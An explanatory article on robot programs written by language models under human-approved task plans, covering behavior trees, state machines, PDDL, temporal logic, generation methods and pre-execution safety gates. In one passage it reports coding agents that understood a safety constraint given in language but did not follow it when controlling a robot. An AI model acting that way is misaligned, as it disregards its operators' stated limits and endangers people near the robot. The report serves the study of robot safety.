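# Robot control code written by generative models under human-supervised plans

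## What a robot program is made of, and who writes which part

A robot program is the software that turns a goal, such as fetching an object, into commands for motors. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote these programs by hand or trained neural networks to replace pieces of them. Since 2022, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have also been able to write working robot code from an instruction in ordinary English. In some systems, a person now reads, corrects and approves a task plan, which states what the robot will do and in what order, and a generative model writes the program that carries it out. The plan can be a list of steps, a graph, a logical formula or a behavior tree (a tree of actions and conditions that the robot keeps re-evaluating as it works).

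A small household errand is enough to see the parts. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, told a simulated mobile robot to search the pantry for bread, then the fridge, and to put the bread on a table if it found any. In words, a plan for this might read:

1. Go to the pantry and look for bread. If there is some, pick it up.
2. If there is none, go to the fridge, open it and look there. If there is bread, pick it up.
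3. If the robot is holding bread, go to the table and put it down.
4. If neither place has bread, stop and report that.

The last step is not in the instruction, so someone had to decide it. A reader who wants the robot to check the freezer too can say so before it moves.

### From the plan down to the motors

Skills sit below the plan, and each is a named ability with declared inputs and outputs. Salfity and colleagues' simulated robot had six: navigate, detect, pick, place, open and close. "Pick" takes the name of an object and reports success or failure. The skill itself determines how the arm reaches the object.

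Primitives are the basic functions a robot program can call. To pick up a loaf of bread, a perception primitive first marks which pixels in the camera image belong to the bread and works out where the loaf lies. An inverse kinematics primitive then solves for joint angles that bring the gripper to it. Specifying the gripper's position and orientation takes six numbers, which impose six constraints on the joints. For an arm with *d* joints, the solutions therefore form a set of dimension *d* − 6, as Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*. An arm with seven joints has one degree of freedom left over, so the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. The software has to pick one of these solutions, and in some of them the elbow would hit a shelf.

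Motion planning finds a route to the chosen pose. Garrett and colleagues define the problem over configurations, where a configuration *q* lists every joint value and is a point in a space *Q*. A function *F*(*q*) equals 1 if the configuration is allowed (usually, if nothing collides) and 0 otherwise. Given a start *q*₀ and a set of acceptable end configurations *Q*\*, the planner looks for a continuous path τ with τ(0) = *q*₀, τ(1) in *Q*\*, and *F*(τ(λ)) = 1 for every λ from 0 to 1. The two most common kinds of algorithm sample configurations at random or optimize a trajectory numerically. Neither can prove that no path exists, so a skill that calls one needs a time limit to stop it from searching indefinitely when, for example, the robot can't reach the back of the fridge.

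The lowest layer is a fast controller, a loop that compares measured joint positions with the intended ones and corrects the motors. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists a rate of 1,000 cycles a second for the company's arms. At that rate, the arm accepts torque, position or velocity commands and returns joint measurements with an estimate of outside forces. The higher layers run more slowly. Lecture slides from the Czech Technical University allow a few seconds for driving somewhere or picking something up, and minutes for planning a mission.

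| Layer | In the bread task | Typical time scale | Who writes it | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task plan | Pantry, then fridge, then table | Minutes | A person or a model | All of it |
| Skill | Pick up the bread | A few seconds | Engineers or a model | Its name and inputs |
| Primitives | Find the loaf, solve for joint angles, plan a path | Often under a second | Engineers, with trained networks for perception | Usually nothing |
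| Fast controller | Keep the joints on the path | About a millisecond | Usually the robot's maker | Nothing |

These speeds explain why language models write programs ahead of time. On a physical robot, the faster of Salfity and colleagues' two models took 50 to 70 seconds to look up the available skills and write a behavior tree. Preliminary tests took 5 to 10 seconds when the model already had the skill information. Five seconds is 5,000 cycles of a Franka arm's controller, so a model this slow cannot run inside the control loop. It can still write the loop in advance for an ordinary computer to run at full speed.

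### Where the model's authorship stops

Systems differ most in the skill row of the table. Salfity and colleagues let the model write the tree but keep the skill code inside the robot, where the model cannot read or change it. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* describes a 2026 system with a similar restriction. The model may request a skill, name an object and set a few bounded parameters, but it never specifies a pose, a joint angle or a trajectory.

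*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) also uses skills that the model doesn't write, but it has no advance plan. Engineers write each skill as a small behavior tree with guards, which are conditions the robot rechecks at every update. If one fails, the motion stops. An onboard language model picks the next skill after seeing the result of the last one. Developers can review every skill, but nobody can approve the whole errand beforehand because the model hasn't yet chosen the later steps.

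*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to break a task into named sub-operations, write each one, and add a readable top-level program that calls them. The prompt does not allow flat lists of low-level calls. The model writes both the top-level program, which is the part a person would want to read, and most of the code beneath it.

A model confined to existing skills can only recombine motions that engineers have prepared and ideally tested. Letting it write the code inside the skills gives the robot motions nobody prepared, but more of the robot's behavior then comes from code that no engineer has looked at. Most of the hard questions about approved plans concern this second kind of system.

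### Hand-written layers, from Shakey onward

The layers are much older than language models. Between 1966 and 1972, the Artificial Intelligence Center at SRI, a Californian research institute, developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors shaped like cat whiskers. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes the system's five levels. The first and lowest was the vehicle and its radio links. The second was a set of low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT. The third was a set of intermediate-level actions such as PUSH and GO TO, which programmers built from the low-level ones, with error correction included. The fourth was a planner called STRIPS, and the fifth was an executive called PLANEX, which started and monitored each action.

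STRIPS put together a sequence of pre-programmed actions for a given task (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). Planners of this type describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and its effects. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer et al., 2026) gives the example of moving a cube into a drawer. The drawer must be open and the robot must be holding the cube, and afterwards the cube is in the drawer and no longer on the table. The planner searches for a chain of such actions that reaches the goal.

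In 1972, software could already work out the order of Shakey's actions, but SRI's programmers wrote the actions. Systems that pair an approved plan with generated code nearly reverse this division of work. People focus on the order of the steps, and a model writes the code for the actions.

Shakey's successors had trouble executing their plans. The standard design of the early 1980s sensed the world, made a plan and carried it out, with information flowing only in that direction. If a step went wrong, the later steps ran anyway, even if they no longer fit the situation. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which researchers had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop button after a wrong turn. Around 1990, several groups reached a similar solution, in which a controller holds a library of hand-crafted behaviors, a sequencer chooses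 among them as conditions change, and a deliberator does the slow planning. Gat also asked that behaviors "fail cognizantly", meaning that a behavior may fail but must detect that it has. This is still a good test of a skill. A "pick" skill fails the test if it reports success with an empty gripper, because the robot then goes to the table without the bread.

Another difficulty is that the layers depend on one another. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put a pot on a stove burner. In a plan that ignores geometry, the robot moves to the pot, picks it up, carries it to the burner and puts it down. If a kettle already occupies the burner, no choice of grasp or path can make that plan work, and the robot needs a new plan that moves the kettle first. Methods for task and motion planning therefore search for the steps and the motions together. This dependence also complicates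 human approval of plans. If a jar stands in front of the bread and the approved plan has no step for moving it, the program must either do something nobody approved or stop and ask.

### Code as Policies

Language models were first used in robot programs as planners that chose from a fixed set of skills. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had the model write the program instead. Asked to move a drink can "a bit to the right", a planner working in English produces three steps (pick up the can, move a bit right, put it down), but the robot may not have a skill for the middle step. Their model wrote a short program that drives the gripper to the can until it holds it, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, the value the model chose for "a bit", and lets go.

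The method was few-shot prompting, which needed no new training. The prompt began with hints, mostly import statements listing the perception and control functions the model could call. A few examples followed, each an instruction written as a code comment and then the code to carry it out. The new instruction was the last comment in the prompt, and the model continued the text with code.

The generated code could also call functions that did not exist. Ordinary software parsed the program, found the undefined functions and prompted the model to write each one, then repeated the search inside the new functions until nothing was missing. For example, if a program called an undefined function for the area of an object's bounding box, the model would write that function from its name. This recursive definition kept the top level of the program short and readable. It also improved the code. On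 37 robotics programming problems, the largest model passed 95% with recursive definition and 81% when it wrote everything at one level.

In simulated table-top tasks with blocks and bowls, how generated code compared with other methods depended on whether the tasks were new. On familiar spatial tasks, CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, succeeded 97% of the time and generated code 89%. When both the instructions and the objects or places in them were new, CLIPort's success rate fell to essentially zero. Generated code succeeded 62% of the time on the spatial tasks and 80% on the multi-step ones, where a planner working in English reached 64%.

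Before running a program, Liang and colleagues checked that it contained no import statements, no variable names starting with a double underscore, and no calls to two Python commands that execute arbitrary text. These checks protect the computer, but a program that sends the arm to the wrong place can still pass them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumed every instruction was feasible and that they could not tell in advance whether a given program would be correct. In later work, the model can run its code, read the result and revise the code, which makes it a coding agent. Benchmarks such as CaP-X vary how basic the primitives are.

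### Robots with no program to read

The main alternative to a robot program is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text and fine-tune it to output actions, often in short chunks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) lists RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 among the landmark VLAs. A VLA may do very well when asked for bread, but a reviewer can approve only the instruction because there is no program to read.

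Splitting a VLA system into layers does not by itself make it readable. In Helix, a robot system from Figure AI, a slow vision-language model guides a fast policy, which runs 200 times a second, by passing it a vector of numbers. Hi Robot passes subgoals in words, which a person could at least read as they appear.

Recent language models can also look at the camera images and choose each movement themselves. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let coding agents choose how to control a simulated robot. The agents mostly controlled it directly when the simulation paused for them, but when the simulation kept running, 97% of sampled attempts used a program. Developers also combine methods. The system in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) is built around a VLA but hands 14 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

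### What approval of the plan can reach

Salfity and colleagues argue that writing the plan as a behavior tree makes the order of actions and the recovery steps explicit, so that operators and developers can inspect them before, during and after a run. Someone who has never programmed can notice that the robot will search the fridge first, or that it has no instruction for an empty pantry. Fixing either means changing a line or two, which is not possible with a VLA. In their experiments, Salfity and colleagues tested only automatic checks and left inspection by people to future work.

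The doubt is that a person approves the plan, but the code determines how the arm moves. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) observes that a symbolic plan can specify that picking comes before placing without specifying how the robot does either. In the bread task, the approved plan doesn't specify how hard the gripper squeezes, how fast the arm swings past someone standing at the fridge, or what happens if the loaf slips.

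Even a plan that passes a formal check can fail when the robot carries it out. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which uses such a checker, limits its guarantee to the task description that the checker receives. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in that description, in perception or in physical execution. *SLoSa* (2026) tested two planners in 30 trials each of stacking blocks with a real arm, which executed only plans that a formal verifier had accepted. The arm still failed to complete accepted plans in 4 trials for one planner and 5 for the other. These failures were mild and occurred because the arm placed blocks too imprecisely or the stack rose out of its reach.

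A more worrying possibility with generated control is that the model understands a restriction but does not act on it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) reports this in tests on 32 scenes where the safety constraint was expressed only in language. Giving the agents ready-made skills helped them complete more tasks but did not make execution safer, and the least safe combination was GPT-6 Astra with those skills.

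## Plan formats a person can read

The numbered plan for the bread errand is easy to approve partly because it leaves out so much, such as what to do if the loaf slips from the gripper or the fridge door sticks. The writer of a more formal plan has to settle some of these cases, and the format determines which ones. Robotics has no standard format, and most industrial vendors use their own graphical languages (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, 2026).

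### Behavior trees

Behavior trees come from the computer game industry, where developers used them to control characters. The textbook account for robots is *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017). The leaves of the tree are actions and conditions, and the control nodes above them determine which leaves run. The root sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree at a fixed rate. A leaf runs only when a tick reaches it. Every node that receives a tick immediately returns one of three statuses to its parent: Success, Failure, or Running if the work is still under way. A condition such as "Holding bread?" is either true or false, so it never returns Running.

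Two kinds of control node do most of the work:

- A **sequence** ticks its children in order. It stops at the first child that returns Failure or Running and returns that same status. It returns Success only if every child succeeds.
- A **selector**, which Colledanchise and Ögren call a fallback, also ticks its children in order, but stops at the first one that returns Success or Running. It returns Failure only if every child fails.

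A parallel node ticks all its *N* children, succeeds when *M* of them have succeeded, and fails once too many have failed for *M* to succeed. A decorator has one child and changes its status or limits its attempts. For example, a "Not" decorator turns Success into Failure and Failure into Success.

The bread errand could look like this as a tree, with children in order from top to bottom:

```
Sequence: fetch bread
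├─ Selector: get bread
│  ├─ Sequence: try the pantry
│  │  ├─ Go to pantry
│  │  ├─ Detect bread
│  │  └─ Pick bread
│  ├─ Sequence: try the fridge
│  │  ├─ Go to fridge
│  │  ├─ Open fridge
│  │  ├─ Detect bread
│  │  └─ Pick bread
│  └─ Not
│     └─ Report that there is no bread
├─ Go to table
└─ Place bread
```

The "Not" is there because a report normally succeeds. Without it, "get bread" would succeed too, and the robot would drive to the table with an empty gripper.

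Suppose the root ticks once a second, the pantry is empty and there is bread in the fridge. Suppose also that each sequence and selector has memory, meaning it records which children have finished and resumes at the one still running.

| Tick | What happens | Root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | "Go to pantry" returns Running while the robot drives. | Running |
| 9 | "Go to pantry" returns Success and "Detect bread" returns Failure, so "try the pantry" returns Failure. Within the same tick, the selector moves on to the fridge, and "Go to fridge" returns Running. | Running |
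| 10–14 | "Go to fridge" returns Running. | Running |
| 15–18 | "Go to fridge" returns Success, and "Open fridge" starts and returns Running. | Running |
| 19–23 | "Open fridge" and "Detect bread" return Success. "Pick bread" returns Running. | Running |
| 24–30 | "Pick bread" returns Success, and so do "try the fridge" and "get bread". "Go to table" returns Running. | Running |
| 31–33 | "Go to table" returns Success, and "Place bread" returns Running. | Running |
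| 34 | "Place bread" returns Success. | Success |

Without memory, the robot would never reach the fridge. In the textbook's standard version, sequences and selectors restart from their first child on every tick. Each time the robot found the pantry empty and set off for the fridge, the next tick would run "Go to pantry" first, sending it back.

Software libraries differ in which version they call "Sequence". Colledanchise and Ögren use that name for the node that starts over, and mark nodes with memory with an asterisk. In *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024), "Sequence" resumes its running child, and "ReactiveSequence" rechecks earlier children. So the same drawing can describe a robot that brings the bread or one that is stuck beside the pantry, and a reviewer can't tell which without knowing which library will run the tree.

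Memory can also cause errors. If the loaf falls at tick 27, the root has already recorded "get bread" as done, so the robot drives on and tries to place bread it no longer has. An engineer can fix this by putting the condition "Holding bread?" ahead of the search and removing the memory from the nodes above it, so that every tick checks the gripper. When the check fails, the search starts again and the root halts the drive to the table, following the rule for reactive sequences in *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024). The robot still searches the pantry, though, rather than the floor. The check also fails when the robot puts the loaf down on purpose, so the tree needs a condition at the front, "Bread on table?", that ends the task before the robot goes back to the pantry.

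SequSequences and selectors are easy to mix up, and doing so changes what the robot does. If "get bread" is a sequence, it fails at tick 9 because the pantry is empty, and the robot stops without checking the fridge or reporting anything. If the writer swaps every sequence and selector in the tree, "try the pantry" succeeds as soon as the robot arrives, before it has looked, and the same happens at the fridge. The robot then reports that there is no bread and drives to the table, and the root returns Success.

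A tree shows the order of attempts but not the reason for a failure, because all failures produce the same status. If the robot finds bread in the pantry but drops it while picking it up, "try the pantry" fails and the robot goes to the fridge, as though the pantry had been empty. If the fridge door then sticks, the robot wrongly reports that there is no bread.

### State machines

A state machine can represent those failures separately. It has states, such as "searching the pantry" or "carrying bread", and transitions between them, drawn as arrows labeled with the events that trigger them. A "no bread" arrow can lead from the pantry to the fridge, and a "pick failed" arrow can lead back to a second attempt. In the version Filippone and colleagues describe, a state may have one behavior on entry, another on exit and an activity in between, and may contain smaller states.

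If the robot must be able to switch from any of *n* states to any other, the diagram needs *n*(*n* − 1) arrows, which is 12 for four states and 90 for ten. Colledanchise and Ögren compare these arrows to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, because control jumps elsewhere and does not have to return. Removing a state means revising every arrow that leads to it. When two events occur within one update, such as "loaf dropped" and "arrived at table", the diagram may not show which arrow the robot follows.

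In theory, state machines and behavior trees can describe the same executions, so the choice depends mostly on which format people find easier to write and read. There is little evidence that either is clearly better. In a controlled experiment by Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025), *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, end users rated both formats above the midpoint of a five-point scale for comprehension, and state machines scored marginally higher on usability. Dragule and colleagues also concluded that end users need basic training in either format, which suggests that not everyone can read such a plan unprepared. According to *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024), industry still preferred state machines, while behavior trees were becoming the state of the art in research.

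### Computation graphs and symbolic plans

A computation graph shows where each piece of data comes from. In a graph for picking up the bread, edges might lead from the camera image through the primitives that find the loaf to the one that solves for joint angles. Other edges can carry conditions for branching. Graph-as-Policy uses this format and tests its programs in simulation. A reviewer can see that the grasp depends on a camera image, and could ask how old that image is by the time the arm moves. The graph describes lower-level operations than a behavior tree does, which makes it longer and harder to follow for someone who only wants to know whether the robot will check the fridge.

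Symbolic plans go the other way and describe only facts and actions. The usual language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which an engineer writes down the preconditions and effects of every action. "Pick" might look like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?object ?place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?place)
                     (located ?object ?place)
                     (hand-empty))
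  :effect (and (holding ?object)
               (not (located ?object ?place))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

In words, the robot must be at the object's location with an empty gripper, and afterwards it is holding the object. Software can use such entries to check that the state after each step of a plan meets the next step's requirements. None of the other formats requires this information.

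However, basic PDDL assumes that the starting facts are known. If they include the bread being in the fridge, the planner produces a plan that goes straight there. The plan leaves out the most important part of the errand, which is looking in one place and then the other. Handling that search requires either an extension of the language or a new plan after each discovery. Someone also has to write the action descriptions, and *Code-BT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the time it takes to write these files by hand among the main drawbacks of planning methods.

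### A safety rule in temporal logic

All of these formats describe what the robot will do. Linear temporal logic describes what must hold over time, whatever the robot does. It treats a run as a sequence of moments and adds operators to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every moment from now on" and **F** means "at this moment or some later one". A safety rule for the bread errand might be:

**G** (driving → ¬fridge_open)

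The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", so the formula reads "At every moment, if the robot is driving, then the fridge is not open." In other words, the robot must never drive while the fridge is open.

The bread tree breaks this rule because the robot leaves for the table at tick 24 with the fridge still open. A reader can easily miss the error because the tree lists actions, and the error is a missing action. Adding "Close fridge" after the pick would satisfy the rule if the arm can push the door shut while the gripper holds a loaf.

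A formula can be exact and still miss what a person wants. If the fridge has no bread in it, the robot opens the door, reports, and stops. The rule holds because the robot isn't driving, but the fridge stays open. Preventing that takes a second formula, **G** (fridge_open → **F** ¬fridge_open), or "whenever the fridge is open, it is closed at some later moment". This formula sets no deadline, so no monitor can prove from a finite recording that the robot has broken it. The first rule is also too strict in one respect, because a person who opens the fridge while the robot is driving past makes it false.

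A temporal logic formula therefore states prohibitions explicitly but doesn't show the actions or how the robot determines that "fridge_open" is true, which might depend on a door sensor or a guess from a camera image. *Languages for Specifying Missions of Robotic Applications* places temporal logic among logical languages that are intricate and difficult to use, and a reviewer will probably need the plain-words version alongside the formula.

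### Asking a model for a tree

The simplest way to get a plan from a language model is to give it the task and the list of skills and ask for a finished tree, usually in XML, a text format with nested tags. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) tested this with two general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 32 navigation and 20 manipulation tasks in a robot simulator. It counted a tree as successful if the tree ran and reached the goal.

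They compared these models with their own one-billion-parameter model, BTGenBot-2, which is small enough to run on the robot. To train it, they had GPT-4o mini write variants of 570 trees from open-source robot projects, producing 5,204 synthetic trees, each with a task description and a list of actions. Two validators could be added to either kind of model. One rejects a tree before it runs if the XML is malformed or the tree contains an action the robot doesn't have. The other monitors the run and requests a new subtree from the model if a failure is about to spread too far for the tree to recover.

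| Successful trees, with no example in the prompt | Easy (18) | Medium (18) | Hard (16) | All (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 17 | 15 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with validators | 18 | 15 | 7 | 40 |
| BTGenBot-2 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 44 |
| BTGenBot-2 with validators | 18 | 17 | 12 | 47 |

The general models did about as well as the small model, BTGenBot-2, on easy tasks but worse on hard ones, which involved unfamiliar actions and recovery from faults. Adding one example to the prompt raised each general model to 44 successes and BTGenBot-2 with validators to 51. Newer general models may have closed the gap. Izzo and colleagues ran only the easy tasks on real robots. BTGenBot-2 completed 17 of 18 within three attempts, and all 18 with the validators.

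Izzo and colleagues also had three experts vote on whether each tree matched its task description, which is close to what a human reviewer does. Of the 52 trees that BTGenBot-2 generated without validators, the experts accepted 49 but only 44 worked, so they accepted at least five that failed. Invalid XML can explain at most two of those five.

The validators also have limits. The first would accept both swapped bread trees because they are well-formed and use only permitted actions. The second changes the tree during the run, so a person who approved the original hasn't seen the part the robot is now following. Salfity and colleagues' agent also has a check for permitted skills.

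### Writing Python first

Language models have seen far more Python than behavior trees. Zhang and colleagues use this by having the model write restricted Python, which ordinary software then converts into a tree. The model first picks the functions it needs from a library of names and descriptions. It then writes small blocks of code in several rounds, using only nested "if" and "if not" statements that end in True or False. Software checks each answer for format, syntax and obedience to these rules, and returns any errors to the model. For the bread errand, one block might be:

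```python
def get_bread():
    if not try_pantry():
        if not try_fridge():
            return False
    return True
```

A parser extracts the code's structure and maps it onto the tree. Here, the robot tries the fridge only if the pantry fails, so the block becomes a selector. A chain of plain "if" statements, in which each step depends on the one before it, becomes a sequence.

Zhang and colleagues tested Code-BT on 24 household tasks with four models from 2024. With GPT-4o, 20 trees passed, compared with 13 for the best variant of direct prompting. The other models improved from 17 to 21 (DeepSeek-V2.5), from 12 to 16 (Llama 3.1) and from 12 to 19 (Qwen2.5). The simulator that judged the trees was a language model working in text, without physics, so these figures reflect only the trees' logic and not physical failures such as a gripper missing an object or a door sticking.

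Removing parts of the system gave the most useful results. When a language model instead of the parser converted the Python into a tree, the pass rate fell by 42 percentage points with DeepSeek and 29 with GPT-4o, because the model often lost the control logic. Removing the error feedback lowered it by 42 and 50 points. A second automatic evaluation, in which a language model scored trees out of 100 for qualities including logic and readability, was much less informative. With DeepSeek, Code-BT's trees averaged 77.9 and some directly prompted ones 82.3, although more of the Code-BT trees passed.

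### Letting the model choose only within a node

A person can also write the tree and leave the model a few choices inside it. Wake and Wagle (2026), in *SharedKV-BT*, attach a short list of options to each node. At an "acquire" node, for example, the model chooses an object and one of three ways to grasp it. It doesn't write its answer freely. The software scores each option *c*, which consists of word fragments *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, by how likely the model finds it on average:

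score(*c*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ log P(*t*ⱼ | *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *x* is the text that describes the task, the current state and the choice to make. The software picks the option with the highest score. It processes the shared description of the task and state only once and scores all the options together. This was 2.4 to 4.2 times faster than generating an answer under the same restrictions. After each action, a separate check confirms the postcondition before the tree continues, even if the model's output marks the step as done.

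In a simulated task of sorting four grocery items into bins, a model with three billion parameters made the right choice in 113 of 120 saved situations when it was given only the options at the current tree node. When it was given every skill, object and destination at once, it made the right choice in 90. It completed 18 of 30 full runs with the shorter list and none with the full list. After picking up an item, the model with the full list kept choosing to pick something up, which the tree rejected each time.

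Across four manipulation tasks, the system completed 102 of 120 runs, and Wake and Wagle attribute the 18 failures to the physical skills. They ran all robot tests in simulation, and some of the postcondition checks used facts from the simulator that a real robot would have to sense. The method also works poorly when none of the options is right. When given the option to abstain, the model abstained in 28 of 30 such cases, but it chose correctly in only 17 of 30 cases that had a right answer.

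*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser version of this idea on two real robots, a Boston Dynamics Spot and a small drone. GPT-4o interpreted typed commands and triggered behaviors in a hand-made behavior tree. The average score was 0.94 over 20 test cases with ten runs each. Timed movement commands scored lowest, at 0.80 to 0.87. For these commands, the system used a default speed when the user gave none.

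### Keeping the logic in the readable part

When a model writes both the plan and the code beneath it, the plan can be readable and still omit much of what determines the robot's behavior. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) measured how much is omitted from plans written in Playful, a scripting language in which each line states a condition and the action to run while it holds. The robot evaluates all lines continuously, their order doesn't matter, and priorities decide which action runs when two need the same part of the body. Playful turns the script into a behavior tree, and Python modules underneath do the sensing and moving.

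A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the script and the Python together for two behaviors of a Pepper humanoid robot. In one, the robot greets visitors, and in the other, it patrols a place and politely keeps people away. The agent had Playful's documentation but no training on the language. In one condition, it also had a page of expert guidelines that required the script to show every safety constraint and to describe the behavior fully enough that nobody would need to read the Python.

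The robot worked both with and without the guidelines, though Berenz and colleagues report no success rate. Without the guidelines, the script held 40 pieces of decision logic and the Python held 41, so someone who read only the script would have missed half of the logic. With them, the script held 76 and the Python held 19. The second behavior also reused 61% of the Python from the first, compared with 15% without the guidelines. The study covered only one robot and two simple behaviors, but it suggests that a model needs explicit instructions to keep its decisions in the script, where a reviewer will look. Even with the guidelines, 11 conditions that affected the robot's behavior remained in the Python.

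## How people review plans, and when the system must ask them

Someone could read every line of the bread plan and approve it even though it leaves the fridge open. People can also intervene before the plan is written and after the robot starts, but they see different information at each point.

| Decision | What the person sees | What they can realistically catch | What they will probably miss |
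|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the command | The instruction, and perhaps a question from the system | A dangerous request or a missing fact, such as which table | How the robot will do the task |
| Approve the plan | Steps, a tree or a formula | A wrong object, a wrong order, a missing branch | Speed, force, poor grasps, errors in the code |
| Approve a change | A few options or a report of a failure, while the robot waits | A wrong option | Effects on later steps |
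| Stop the robot | The robot moving | A visible mistake, such as picking up the wrong object | Anything too fast to interrupt |

### Screening the command

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that examines a command, such as "bring the bread and the bread knife to the table," before any planning starts. SafeGate can authorize the command, reject it, or defer it, which usually means asking a person for more information.

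A language model first looks for hazards. It receives the command, a description of the scene, whatever the system knows about the user, and a list of the robot's capabilities. It fills in a matrix of three levels of analysis by four types of hazard, which Obi and colleagues adapted from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a standard for machinery. For the knife, the twelve cells might contain:

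| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task (the command alone) | The blade can cut someone | A robot carrying a knife can frighten people | The gripper may not hold a thin handle | The knife stays out afterwards |
| Environment | Someone is standing on the route | A visitor isn't expecting the robot | The fridge door blocks the camera | The table is low enough for a toddler to reach |
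| User | The user may be unable to step aside | The user may be easily confused | The user may grab the knife too early | The user may be a child |

For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether anything can prevent it, and how certain the model is. It also lists missing facts, such as the user's age, and marks which are critical to the decision.

The next stage matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote. A template for sharp objects would contain the conditions that make carrying one acceptable, with blanks for the object and the people nearby. Fixed rules then make the decision. The software goes through them in order and stops at the first one that applies:

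1. Reject the command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard. By default, "severe" means that the model rated it high or critical.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure about a hazard that it rated critical.
6. Otherwise, authorize the command.

If the model marked the user's age as critical, rule 4 would make the system ask about it and then repeat the analysis with the answer. Rule 3 requires more work from the user, because answering a question can't fix a missing template. The system instead asks the user to create one, so someone who only wanted bread has to work out what makes a knife safe to carry.

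For an authorized command, the software fills in the templates and combines them into a contract with three kinds of condition. *Invariants* must hold throughout the task, such as the knife staying at least half a meter from everyone. *Guards* must hold before a particular action, so the robot might put the knife down only if nobody's hand is on the table. *Abort conditions* stop the robot at once, for example if someone touches its arm.

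The planner receives the contract as instructions in ordinary language. A verifier then steps through the finished plan, tracking where the robot, objects and people would be after each step, and checks every condition. If the planner can't repair a plan that fails, the system rejects the command. During execution, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both before and after. A violation halts the robot, and the monitor blocks all later actions.

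Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decision stage on 230 synthetic commands that experts had labeled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two language models that judged each command from a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check commands against safety constraints but cannot defer. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

| Method | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands deferred |
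|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – |

GPT-4o alone also authorized no unsafe commands, so the matrix and templates did not make the decisions safer on this benchmark. They made the system more useful by letting it authorize many more of the safe commands. But SafeGate should have asked about ambiguous commands, and it did so less often than either model alone. It may do better on safe commands partly because it asks fewer questions overall. The benchmark had 100 unsafe commands, and a gate that wrongly authorizes 3% of such commands would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of authorizing none of them.

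The second test used 30 scenes in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. In 10 scenes, harmless elements combined into a hazard. In another 10, important information was missing, and in the last 10, the action succeeded but left something dangerous behind. SafeGate blocked all 30 commands, while RoboGuard authorized 28. But every scene was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would also have blocked all 30. Obi and colleagues also describe tests on a physical robot but give no numbers.

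The decision rules are fixed, but a language model supplies the facts they depend on. If the model doesn't list the knife as a hazard, the gate may find that none of the first five rules applies and authorize the command. The contract then contains no condition about the knife, so the verifier and the monitor miss it too. A wrong rating can also let a hazard through, because rule 1 doesn't apply if the model rates an unpreventable hazard moderate instead of high. Obi and colleagues criticize constraint-based systems for catching only what an engineer thought to check. SafeGate has a similar weakness, because it catches only what the model lists. Showing the hazard list to the person who approves the plan might help them spot what's missing. A separate check determines whether the robot has the skills for a request.

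### Judging a finished plan

No one seems to have planted known errors in plans for a physical robot and counted how many of them reviewers missed. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement. Thirty people recruited online judged written plans for an imaginary robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. They earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. They judged two plans from a classical planner, which was always correct, and two in each of three conditions with GPT-4o, whose plans were wrong half the time.

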